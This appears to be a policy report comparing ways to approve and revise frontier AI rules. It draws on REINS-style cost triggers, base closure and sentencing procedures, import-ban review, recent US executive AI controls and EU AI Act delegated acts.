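Agencies could also split one rule into two, or postpone its expensive parts. If the estimate covers only five years, it omits the cost of a duty that begins in the sixth. How often agencies do any of this is unknown. A researcher could look for evidence by comparing how many Florida rules have estimates just below $1 million with how many have estimates just above it. A large surplus below $1 million would suggest that agencies were changing either their rules or their estimates to stay under the threshold.

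Businesses can push cost estimates the other way. According to Ballotpedia's *Tennessee Enacts REINS-style bill, the second REINS state in 2026* (2026), Tennessee agencies must try to notify every affected trade association and respond to its feedback in the cost statement. *New Rules for Making New Rules*, advice to businesses from the law firm Baker Donelson, urges them to prepare cost data for the 45-day comment period and describes "new leverage points" throughout the process.

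### A cost trigger for a handful of AI developers

Suppose the testing rule covers five frontier developers and costs each of them $5 million a year. The five-year total of $125 million is far above every trigger in the table. The annual total of $25 million is well below the federal threshold for a major rule, which is $100 million a year, although OIRA could still classify the rule as major on other grounds.

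The burden on each company would be light. A large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a $5 million cost would be at most 1.5% of its average yearly spending. A rule that cost 25,000 small shops $1,000 each would have the same total cost and could hurt far more businesses. The trigger in South Carolina's Small Business Regulatory Freedom Act is based on total cost, so it does not distinguish small businesses from large companies.

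The definition of cost could matter more than the dollar threshold for a major rule. If a model would earn $1 billion a month and required testing delayed its release by three days, the developer would lose about $100 million in revenue. If lost revenue counted as a cost, that one short delay at one company would be enough to make the rule major.

The developers would supply most of the figures. An agency that regulates thousands of shops can compare their reports and discard outliers, but figures from five developers who all benefit from a high estimate would be much harder to check. An independent fiscal office could examine the developers' accounts, but that would add to the delay.

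Cost is also a poor measure of how much an AI rule matters. A rule replacing government tests with tests run by developers might save money while removing the main safeguard, and the 2024 version of the REINS Act probably wouldn't have required a vote on it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by requiring approval for one important decision, the definition of covered models, regardless of its economic cost. Congress could do the same for rules that remove a major safety duty.

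Louisiana handles legislative inaction better than Florida does. If the responsible committee holds no hearing within 30 days of receiving the report on a costly rule, the rule can take effect once the governor authorizes it in writing. A similar clause in an AI law would let the president approve a testing rule that Congress had ignored. The president could still refuse, but the rule would no longer fail just because Congress ran out of time, and voters would know which official made the decision.

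## Base closures, sentencing guidelines and import bans under fixed approval deadlines

Louisiana's clause sets a deadline for legislators and specifies what happens if they miss it. Congress has done much the same for military base closures, amendments to the federal sentencing guidelines and bans on certain imports. The president or Congress can reject each of these only within a fixed period, and rejections have been rare. However, frontier AI standards would need revising far more often than a list of bases, which limits how much an AI law could borrow from these procedures.

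### How a base closure list took effect

Closing an unneeded military base saves every taxpayer a little money but eliminates many jobs in one congressional district. Members of Congress therefore had good reason to protect one another's bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. A 1977 law required long studies before any large closure, and the Defense Department closed no major base between then and 1991. Members also suspected administrations of using closures to punish opponents. When the defense secretary proposed his own list of closures in 1990, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee rejected it because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts.

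Congress turned to independent commissions, which recommended military base closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Under the 1990 law that governed the last four rounds, the president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent.

The *Base Closure Statute* gave each participant a deadline. In 1995 the defense secretary had until March 1 to publish a list based on criteria announced in advance. The commission held public hearings and had until July 1 to send the president its own version. The commission could change the secretary's list only where it departed substantially from the criteria or from the plan for the size of the armed forces. The president had until July 15 to accept the whole list or return it with reasons. If he returned it, the commission had until August 15 to revise it, and the round ended unless he approved every recommendation by September 1.

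Once the president sent Congress an approved list, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against the whole list within 45 days, not counting longer recesses. The armed services committees lost control of a resolution after 20 days. Each chamber could debate it for up to two hours and pass it by simple majority, but could not amend it. The president would probably have vetoed the resolution, since he had just approved the list.

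A round of base closures therefore ended if the president did nothing, but went ahead if Congress did nothing.

### Five rounds and five failed votes

Members of Congress introduced ten resolutions against the base-closure lists, and five reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015). All five failed by wide margins.

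| Round | Vote on rejecting the list | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, April 18, 1989 | 43 | 381 | 10% |
| 1991 | House, July 30, 1991 | 60 | 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Senate, September 20, 1993 | 12 | 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | House, September 8, 1995 | 75 | 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | House, October 27, 2005 | 85 | 324 | 21% |

The reviews were also quick. The 1991 round took 109 days, from the defense secretary's announcement of his list on April 12 to the House vote on July 30. The commission reported on July 1, and President Bush (1991) approved all its recommendations on July 10.

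Congress had to accept or reject the whole list, which explains much of this record. A member who wanted to save one base could not offer an amendment, and so could not trade support with colleagues who wanted to save theirs. The member had to persuade a majority to reject every closure on the list, including many that did not harm their own districts. Justice Souter later wrote that Congress had chosen to "bind its hands" so that it could not break up the package.

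Souter argued that courts should not break up the package of base closures either. In 1994 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to review a closure decision that opponents said rested on improper criteria and closed meetings with the Navy. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review the final actions of agencies, and the Court held that the president is not an agency. If a president had to approve AI standards before they took effect, developers might likewise lose their usual grounds for suing. This would remove a common cause of delay, but courts could no longer correct a regulator that ignored the evidence. Congress could preserve judicial review by providing for it in the AI law.

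The whole-list rule still left room to bargain over what happened after approval. In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list that closed large Air Force repair depots in California and Texas, two states with many voters. He then backed a plan to hand much of their work to private companies on the same sites. He told workers at the Texas base that more than two-thirds of their jobs would still be there eight years later. Critics objected that the commission had picked the depots because the Air Force had too many, and that privatizing them would preserve the surplus. A president could similarly approve an AI package that included a testing standard, then interpret the standard so loosely that developers had little to do.

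Evidence on how well the closures lasted is mixed. Business Executives for National Security, a study group, claimed in 1994 that 26 of 67 major bases due to close had reopened or never closed. The Defense Department disputed some of the group's figures.

The last round, in 2005, damaged support for the process. The one-time cost of carrying it out rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The Defense Department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, but Congress had refused as of April 2019. The short deadlines covered only part of the work, and the 2005 round took about ten years from authorization to the last closure.

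### Sentencing guidelines and the crack cocaine amendment

The US Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when they choose prison terms. It sends amendments to Congress by May 1 each year. Congress then has 180 days to change or reject them, and any it leaves alone take effect on November 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*. No elected official has to approve an amendment, and Congress can stop one only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

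The U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed more than 800 amendments between 1987 and 2024, and Congress rejected two, both in 1995 (Sidhu, *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, 2025).

The more contested of the two amendments concerned crack cocaine. Under a 1986 law, 5 grams of crack brought the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the commission had built that 100-to-1 ratio into its guidelines. In 1995 it voted 4–3 to treat the two forms of the drug equally. This was one of 27 amendments it sent to Congress that May, according to *United States v. Graves*, a later court opinion. Both chambers passed a bill rejecting the crack amendment and another on money laundering. President Clinton signed it on October 30, two days before the amendments would have taken effect.

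The same law required the commission to send Congress new recommendations on cocaine sentences. The commission did not lower the guideline ranges for crack until twelve years later, and then by much less than it had proposed in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sentencing Commission's Decision on Retroactivity of the Crack Cocaine Amendment* says that amendment took effect on November 1, 2007, because Congress did not disapprove it. In 2010 Congress reduced the ratio in the statute to 18 to 1 and gave the commission 90 days to revise the guidelines to match.

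The 180-day limit kept each review short, but the dispute still lasted at least 15 years. The commission could change the guidelines but not the minimum sentences, which Congress controlled, so it could not have fully equalized the penalties even if its amendment had survived. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it could revise the tests but not the coverage threshold.

Two rejections out of 800 also make Congress look more permissive than it was, because after 1995 the commission had reason to propose only what Congress would accept. The 2007 amendment may have survived because it was modest.

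Congress can reject individual amendments to the sentencing guidelines, but it must accept or reject a base closure list as a whole. In 1995 it blocked two of 27 amendments. If it had been required to treat them as a single list, it would have had to accept equal penalties for crack and powder cocaine or reject the other 25 amendments too.

### The president's 60 days to refuse an import ban

The International Trade Commission can ban imports that infringe a US patent. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* requires the commission to first consider the effects on public health, competition, US production and consumers. The president then has 60 days to reject the ban on policy grounds, and it takes effect if he does nothing. Presidents have assigned this decision to the US Trade Representative, a member of the president's staff who also weighs foreign relations.

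On June 4, 2013, the commission ordered a ban on some older iPhones and iPads because they infringed a Samsung patent. Samsung had promised to offer fair and reasonable license terms for patents that an industry standard required. Without such a promise, a company whose patent becomes part of a standard can demand an inflated price, because competitors need the patent to make compatible products.

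Michael Froman, the trade representative, disapproved the order on August 3, the sixtieth day. His letter, *Disapproval of the U.S. International Trade Commission's Determination* (2013), cited the effects on competition and consumers. He did not reopen the commission's legal findings, and he noted that Samsung could still seek a remedy in court. He also told the commission to gather fuller evidence on the public interest in similar cases in the future. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first disapproval since 1987 and the sixth ever.

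Two months later, Froman let a ban on some Samsung products stand. Both decisions helped an American company against a Korean competitor, which might have suggested favoritism if Froman had not given a reason that outsiders could check. IP-Watch's *USTR Support Of USITC Ban On Samsung Imports Contrasts With Earlier Position* (2013) reported that concern over patents essential to a standard had been a major reason for the August refusal.

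A named official working for the president decided within the time limit and published his reasons. The president did not sign the letter, but voters could reasonably hold him responsible for it. Workers got much less accountability during the silica review, when the White House never explained its delay.

The closest equivalent for AI would be presidential review of an order against a single model. The president could overrule a regulator that had misjudged the wider effects, and would have to do so quickly. But import bans do not take full effect until the 60-day review ends. That is a long time to leave a dangerous model running, so an AI order would have to bind the developer during the review.

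### Deadlines need people to meet them

Congress gave another expert body an even stronger default, but that body never began work. The Affordable Care Act created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The board's proposals were to take effect unless Congress passed a substitute. No president appointed any members, and Congress eventually abolished the board.

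The Medicare board probably fared differently from the base closure commission because members agreed less on the goal. Many in both parties accepted that the country had more bases than it needed, and the commission protected them from blame over which ones closed. There was no such agreement about letting a board cut Medicare payments. AI may be closer to the Medicare case, since members still disagree about whether developers should face binding federal standards at all.

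Even established bodies can run short of members. The Sentencing Commission later went years without enough members to adopt amendments, so Congress had none to review. The International Trade Commission regained its full panel of six only in July 2026, when the Senate confirmed five nominees, according to International Trade Insights' *Trade Newsletter July 2026* (2026).

Under the base closure law, if the president missed the deadline for nominating commissioners, that year's round ended. President Clinton met the deadline for the 1995 round with a placeholder list that included his deputy defense secretary, then replaced the names a few weeks later. The deadline forced him to act, but a president who opposed closures could have canceled the round by missing it, without giving a reason.

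### A yearly package of AI standards

No frontier AI bill described earlier uses a base closure procedure. A version for AI could keep the same intervals between steps but start in October, so Congress would finish before the summer of an election year. If Congress passed the law early in 2027, the first package might follow this schedule.

| Deadline | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2027 | The regulator publishes proposed standards with its reasons | No package in 2028 |
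| February 1, 2028 | After public hearings, an expert commission sends the president a final package | No package in 2028 |
| February 15, 2028 | The president accepts the whole package or returns it with reasons | The president can still approve it until April 1 |
| March 15, 2028 | The commission revises a returned package | The package fails |
| April 1, 2028 | Last day for the president to approve the package | The package fails |
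| 45 days after approval, not counting long recesses | Congress can reject the whole package by joint resolution | The package takes effect |

If the president approved the package on February 15 and Congress took no long recess, the standards would take effect at the end of March, six months after the regulator proposed them. A returned package could take until mid-May, or somewhat later with recesses. These timelines exclude the time the regulator needed to draft its proposal.

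This timetable would give developers a predictable date for new requirements, and voters would see the president accept or refuse the package each year. It would also be lawful after *INS v. Chadha*, because the resolution would go to the president.

However, a yearly cycle is slow for frontier AI. The standards proposed in October 2027 would remain in force until the next package replaced them, around the end of March 2029. If task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would grow almost 23-fold over those 18 months. The regulator would need power to issue interim standards for newly discovered dangers that take effect immediately and last until the next package. A regulator could abuse that power by making most of its rules between packages, so Congress might limit its use to dangers the regulator could not reasonably have addressed in October.

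Making Congress accept or reject a package as a whole may also suit AI standards less well than it suited base closures. Each closure hurt a different district, so opponents were scattered and most members had no reason to join them. Nearly every AI standard would burden the same few developers, which could combine their objections and lobby against the whole package. One unpopular standard could lead Congress to reject a dozen sound ones. Letting Congress reject individual standards, as it can with sentencing amendments, would reduce that risk, though developers could then concentrate their lobbying on the strictest standard.

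A change of president would test the procedure within a year. The next president will take office on January 20, 2029, and would have less than four weeks to answer the second package by February 15. If he or she did nothing by April 1, the package would fail. When a base closure round ended early, the bases stayed open. An AI law would have to state that the previous year's standards remain in force if a package fails, or a president could remove them all by doing nothing.

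Congress could go further and treat the president's silence as approval, as it did for import bans. The package would then move to Congress unless the president refused it in writing by the deadline. A hostile president could still stop it, but would have to take responsibility and explain why. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also replace the regulator and have the new one propose weaker standards the following October.

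Congress might still be able to protect the expert commission's members from dismissal, because they would only make recommendations. Finding members could be harder, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The base closure law addressed a similar conflict of interest by limiting staff on loan from the Defense Department to a third of the commission's personnel. It also barred the department from lending anyone who had worked substantially on closures there in the previous year. An AI law could apply the same limits to people from the developers.

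Congress cannot fully guarantee its own deadlines either, because each chamber can change its procedures without passing a law. The 2005 base closure rules let any member call for a vote on a disapproval resolution, but that September the House allowed only the majority leader or someone the leader chose to do so. The House still voted on the resolution a month later. A similar change for an AI package would make the standards harder to reject and leave voters without a recorded vote if the majority leader chose not to call one.

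## AI controls issued by presidents without Congress

A yearly package of AI standards would need a new law. Presidents Biden and Trump controlled parts of the AI industry without a new law, by using powers Congress had granted for other purposes or by asking companies to cooperate. Some of these controls took effect within days. Biden's main controls did not last through the change of government in January 2025, and there has not yet been a change of government since Trump introduced his.

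### Borrowed powers

An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind a company only if a statute already gives the president or an agency that power. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranks the statutes a president might use, with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, first, followed by export controls and emergency economic powers. It also concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

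These powers are quick to use partly because Congress freed them from the ordinary procedure. The president is not an agency and can sign an order without taking public comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from notice and comment and from the usual court review of agency decisions. Regulations under the Defense Production Act need a comment period of only 30 days, which the government can waive in urgent cases. The White House may still review such regulations through OIRA, but it has little reason to hold up a control the president wants.

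### Reports on large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that later appeared in several of the frontier AI bills. Developers had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their red-teaming. The order did not require permission to train or release a model.

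By January 29, 2024, 91 days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department was requiring AI reports. It still had not published a rule or notice by that July, so Bullock and colleagues had to use the department's social media posts to date the requirement. The Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce had long used this power to survey defense-related industries, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the AI reports as a survey too. Republican officials and some technology lobbyists doubted that a law about industrial production could justify the requirement. Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against it legally weak, but nobody had brought a lawsuit to test them.

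In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation that would have turned the survey into a quarterly duty to report, covering large computing clusters as well as models. The department took comments for 30 days but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the proposal never became final. By the time of the revocation, developers had been subject to the existing reporting requirement for just under a year.

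Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the underlying statute, the Defense Production Act. A later president could therefore restart the survey in about three months, if Congress kept the act in force. Congress had last renewed it in 2019, until September 2025, so even a finished reporting rule would soon have depended on another vote.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

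The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world. It would have given close allies broad exemptions, limited how many chips most other countries could buy, and kept China and other rivals under tighter restrictions. It also covered exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

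Commerce issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency takes public comments. Commerce could do this because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to take comments first. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the requirements, and the public had until the same day to comment.

On May 13, two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The rule had existed for 118 days, and its main requirements had never taken effect.

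The Commerce Department issued the Diffusion Rule under an exemption from prior public comment, which let Biden's officials finish it before Trump's inauguration. The same exemption let Trump's officials drop the rule in four months, without the new round of comments that repealing an ordinary safety rule requires.

The older controls on chip exports to China and some other countries remained in place. Commerce promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on diverted chips and the use of certain Chinese chips. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case rather than presuming it would refuse them, but this measure was narrower and had a different purpose. It is unconfirmed whether Commerce has since issued a general replacement.

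### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

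The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the rest of the text changed very little from a draft leaked on May 22. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

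The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the partners who will use it next. A 30-day limit applies to the officials' early access, but the order sets no limit on how long the chosen partners may have the model before the public does.

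The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The NSA can revise that test without a vote in Congress or a new rule, which avoids relying on an outdated compute threshold. Keeping the test secret may also stop developers from training a model to score just below the cutoff. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has set a sensible cutoff or applied it equally to every company.

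The order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released another powerful model, Claude Fable 5, a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it through a private "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. In *Emergency Pod*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, Schneider (2026) linked the letter to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and to concern about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

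The restriction also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic said it could not enforce such a limit and had to shut the model down for everyone. Commerce also restricted Mythos. Both models came back online at the end of June, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. According to the Cato Institute, Fable returned with new safeguards that limited its capabilities and switched users to weaker models more often.

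OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. On June 26 it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, instead of releasing it to everyone as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements.

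Officials therefore delayed and then cleared GPT-5.6 before the voluntary framework was ready. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, about two months after the order, but did not publish it.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

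*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows that the steps might later become law.

Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Daws (2026) noted in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security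 standards.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord got its first deadlines at a meeting on December 3. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and should announce by then how it will put its controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

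The order of these steps is awkward because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check a company against until the end of January. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could meet every deadline and still set weak ones. The accord would be more useful if the companies published their standards and their auditors' findings, so that outsiders could compare companies.

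### Weeks to make, months to lose

| Control | Time to make | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under Biden's order | At most 91 days from the order | Just under a year |
| Proposed rule on regular reporting | About 10 months from the order to the proposal | Never took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Issued without prior comment | 118 days, with its main duties never applied |
| Framework under Trump's June order | About two months from the order | Finished in August 2026 |
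| Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos | 3 days after Fable's release | About 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No published procedure | 12 days |
| White House accord | 93 days from signing to the first deadline | First deadline is December 31, 2026 |

Officials meant the restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 to end once they were satisfied with the models, so the short duration of those restrictions is not a sign of weakness. Biden's two controls were supposed to last, but the next president ended both within four months of taking office, without asking Congress.

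These controls may disappear so easily partly because more permanent rules take longer to issue. Commerce was able to start the survey in three months, but it took another seven to propose the reporting rule and ran out of time to finish it. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, though a president who controlled the department could still have begun a repeal.

Presidential orders do not guarantee speed. In December 2025, Trump told agencies to act against state AI laws that he considered too restrictive. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of these laws and set rules tying broadband funding to them. The following April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed both tasks. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline to consider a national reporting standard was 90 days after Commerce identified the laws, so a delay at Commerce could also delay the Commission.

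The June order moved faster, perhaps because Mythos had made the danger seem immediate and because the order asked agencies for a voluntary program. Commerce, by contrast, would have had to defend a list of state laws against the states that had passed them.

### Licensing without a license

Critics with very different views of regulation object to how the administration now clears models. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that nobody outside the government knows what made Fable or GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. It opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways. A formal licensing agency must make technical decisions under powers defined by Congress, give reasons and allow appeals. Cato says the government relied on verbal evidence in Fable's case and produced no report of an expert evaluation, even though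 Anthropic said officials had tested the model and assured the company it was safe.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing system". It worries that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of published rules, court review and a role for Congress.

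Other critics disagree about how strong the June order is. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considered its voluntary status a fiction, according to Tech Policy Press. The text supports Sanders, since a developer may legally ignore the framework, but events later that month gave more support to Thierer's view.

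The administration says it works with companies instead of regulating them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the June order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and points to the order's ban on mandatory licensing. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

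Biden's executive order required reports but left developers free to release their models. Under Trump, the government forced two models offline and delayed a third. The Trump administration avoided new regulations, but a company planning a release probably cares more about whether the government might block it.

Speed is a better argument for the informal system. If the jailbreak had made Fable dangerous, the government needed to act within days, and no federal law on frontier AI gave it a procedure for that. The 17 months in the earlier hypothetical would have been too long. Its flexibility also let officials lift the restrictions within weeks, whereas a formal ban might have lasted until someone finished an evaluation.

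The need for speed does not explain the secrecy, because Commerce could have restricted Fable at once and published its reasons a week later, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, which requires the government to publish final orders, the government would lose little time and developers would learn what they had to fix.

### Do companies treat requests as binding?

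Anthropic had to obey the June letter because export restrictions carry legal penalties. OpenAI received only a request and complied two weeks later. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's safety concerns or wanted good relations with an important customer.

Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each day that the public cannot use its new model. Agreeing to a government request for a 12-day delay, the length OpenAI accepted, would cost $120 million. If the developer refuses, the government may shut the model down for 18 days, which would cost $180 million. On these figures alone, refusing is cheaper if the chance of a shutdown is below two in three. If a shutdown would also mean losing a $500 million federal contract, refusing is cheaper only if the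 chance is below about 18%. A company with large government contracts might therefore accept a request even if it thought retaliation fairly unlikely.

The government had already shown that refusing it could be expensive for a company. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court then issued an injunction against the label, according to Fudan University. Companies can sometimes win such disputes in court, but only after accepting the risk and expense of a lawsuit.

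The accord will be a weaker test. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer little, so a company may meet the December deadline just because it is easy. The signatories also have reason to be seen complying, since the same administration awards federal contracts and can restrict their exports. If a company postponed a profitable launch because its auditor objected, that would be much better evidence that the accord matters.

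Companies may also take informal requests less seriously as the government's leverage weakens. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate how AI companies have dealt with the administration. A developer that expects a different president in 2029 may cooperate for now without making lasting changes.

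### Who answers for a refusal?

Trump signed the June order and the accord, so voters know whom to hold responsible for the general policy. They know much less about who is responsible for decisions on individual models. The June order has the NSA director decide which models are covered, but it names nobody who can approve or refuse a release, because officially no release needs approval. The public learned from a news report that GPT-5.6 could launch, and the report credited "the Trump administration".

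The trade representative's 2013 decision on iPhone imports was much easier to judge because he published his reasons, whereas no one was required to publish anything comparable about Fable.

Courts offer limited help to those challenging these controls. Congress exempted export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions, although a company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution. A request is even harder to challenge. Once OpenAI agreed to the limited release, there was no order for a judge to examine, even if customers or competitors harmed by the delay had sued.

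Congressional hearings could fill part of this gap. The Center for American Progress called for hearings on both the Anthropic restrictions and the GPT-5.6 delay. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027. Members could ask officials under oath who made each decision and on what evidence. To reverse a decision, Congress would have to pass a bill, which Trump could veto.

Congress could also replace the informal system. The MONITOR Act would put release approval into law, while the FRONTIER Act would confine the government to emergency orders. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that lasting rules for frontier models would ultimately have to come from Congress, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). What happened to Biden's controls supports their argument. Until Congress acts, the next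 president can end the June order on the first day in office, or keep it and use the same unpublished system against a different set of companies.

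## Parliament and Council control over EU AI Act updates

Biden's AI controls were not based on an AI statute, and the next president ended them within months. The European Union does have an AI statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. The act bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and regulates general-purpose models. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, update some of its details under the supervision of the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Parliament and the Council themselves made the largest change to the act so far when they postponed the high-risk duties in 2026.

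### Delegated acts and implementing acts

A delegated act changes or adds to parts of the law listed in Article 97. These must be "non-essential elements", so the Commission cannot rewrite the main duties this way. The Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of each delegated act at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission they will not object.

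A delegated act takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects, just as a US rule takes effect under the Congressional Review Act if Congress does not disapprove it. But either EU institution can block a delegated act alone, and no president has to sign the objection. Congress had a similar power over federal rules until the Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha*, so it could not adopt the European procedure today.

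Parliament can object only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, vote to do so, however many take part. An objection would therefore fail if 340 members voted for it, 260 voted against and 120 stayed away. The Council can object only with the support of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless either institution opposes renewal at least three months before the end. For most items on the list, including the compute threshold, that deadline is about May 1, 2029, just before the next European elections. A new Parliament that disagreed with the renewal could still revoke the power. ARI's nine-year sunset for a US regulator has the opposite default, because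 the regulator would expire unless renewed.

An implementing act sets uniform details for applying the law, such as the rules for national "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision. Under Article 98, a committee of officials from the member states votes on the Commission's draft. Parliament can complain that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers but cannot block it.

| | Delegated act | Implementing act |
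|---|---|---|
| What it does | Changes or adds to listed parts of the law | Sets uniform details for applying the law |
| Who can stop it | Parliament or the Council | A committee of national officials |
| Votes needed to stop it | 361 members of Parliament, or 20 governments with 65% of the population | 15 governments with 65% of the population |
| Time for review | 3 months, or 6 if extended | Varies |
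| If there is no majority either way | It takes effect | The Commission can usually adopt it |

### Changing the 10²⁵ threshold

Under the act, a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities carries "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Several US bills set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The hypothetical model from earlier, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold but below the US one.

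Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, up or down, by delegated act as technology changes. European legislators therefore classed the threshold as a non-essential detail, whereas most of the US bills leave such a figure at least partly to Congress.

To change the threshold, the European Commission would first consult experts from each member state and normally ask the public for comments. When it amended a climate regulation in the winter of 2025–2026, it took comments for four weeks and discussed them with national experts 45 days after publishing the draft. The Commission would then adopt the new threshold, notify Parliament and the Council, and wait to see whether either objects.

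At that pace, a new threshold would take effect about four and a half months after the Commission published its draft, or seven and a half if Parliament or the Council used the extension. If both said early that they would not object, it might take about two months. The law sets no minimum length for the objection period and does not limit how long the drafting beforehand can take.

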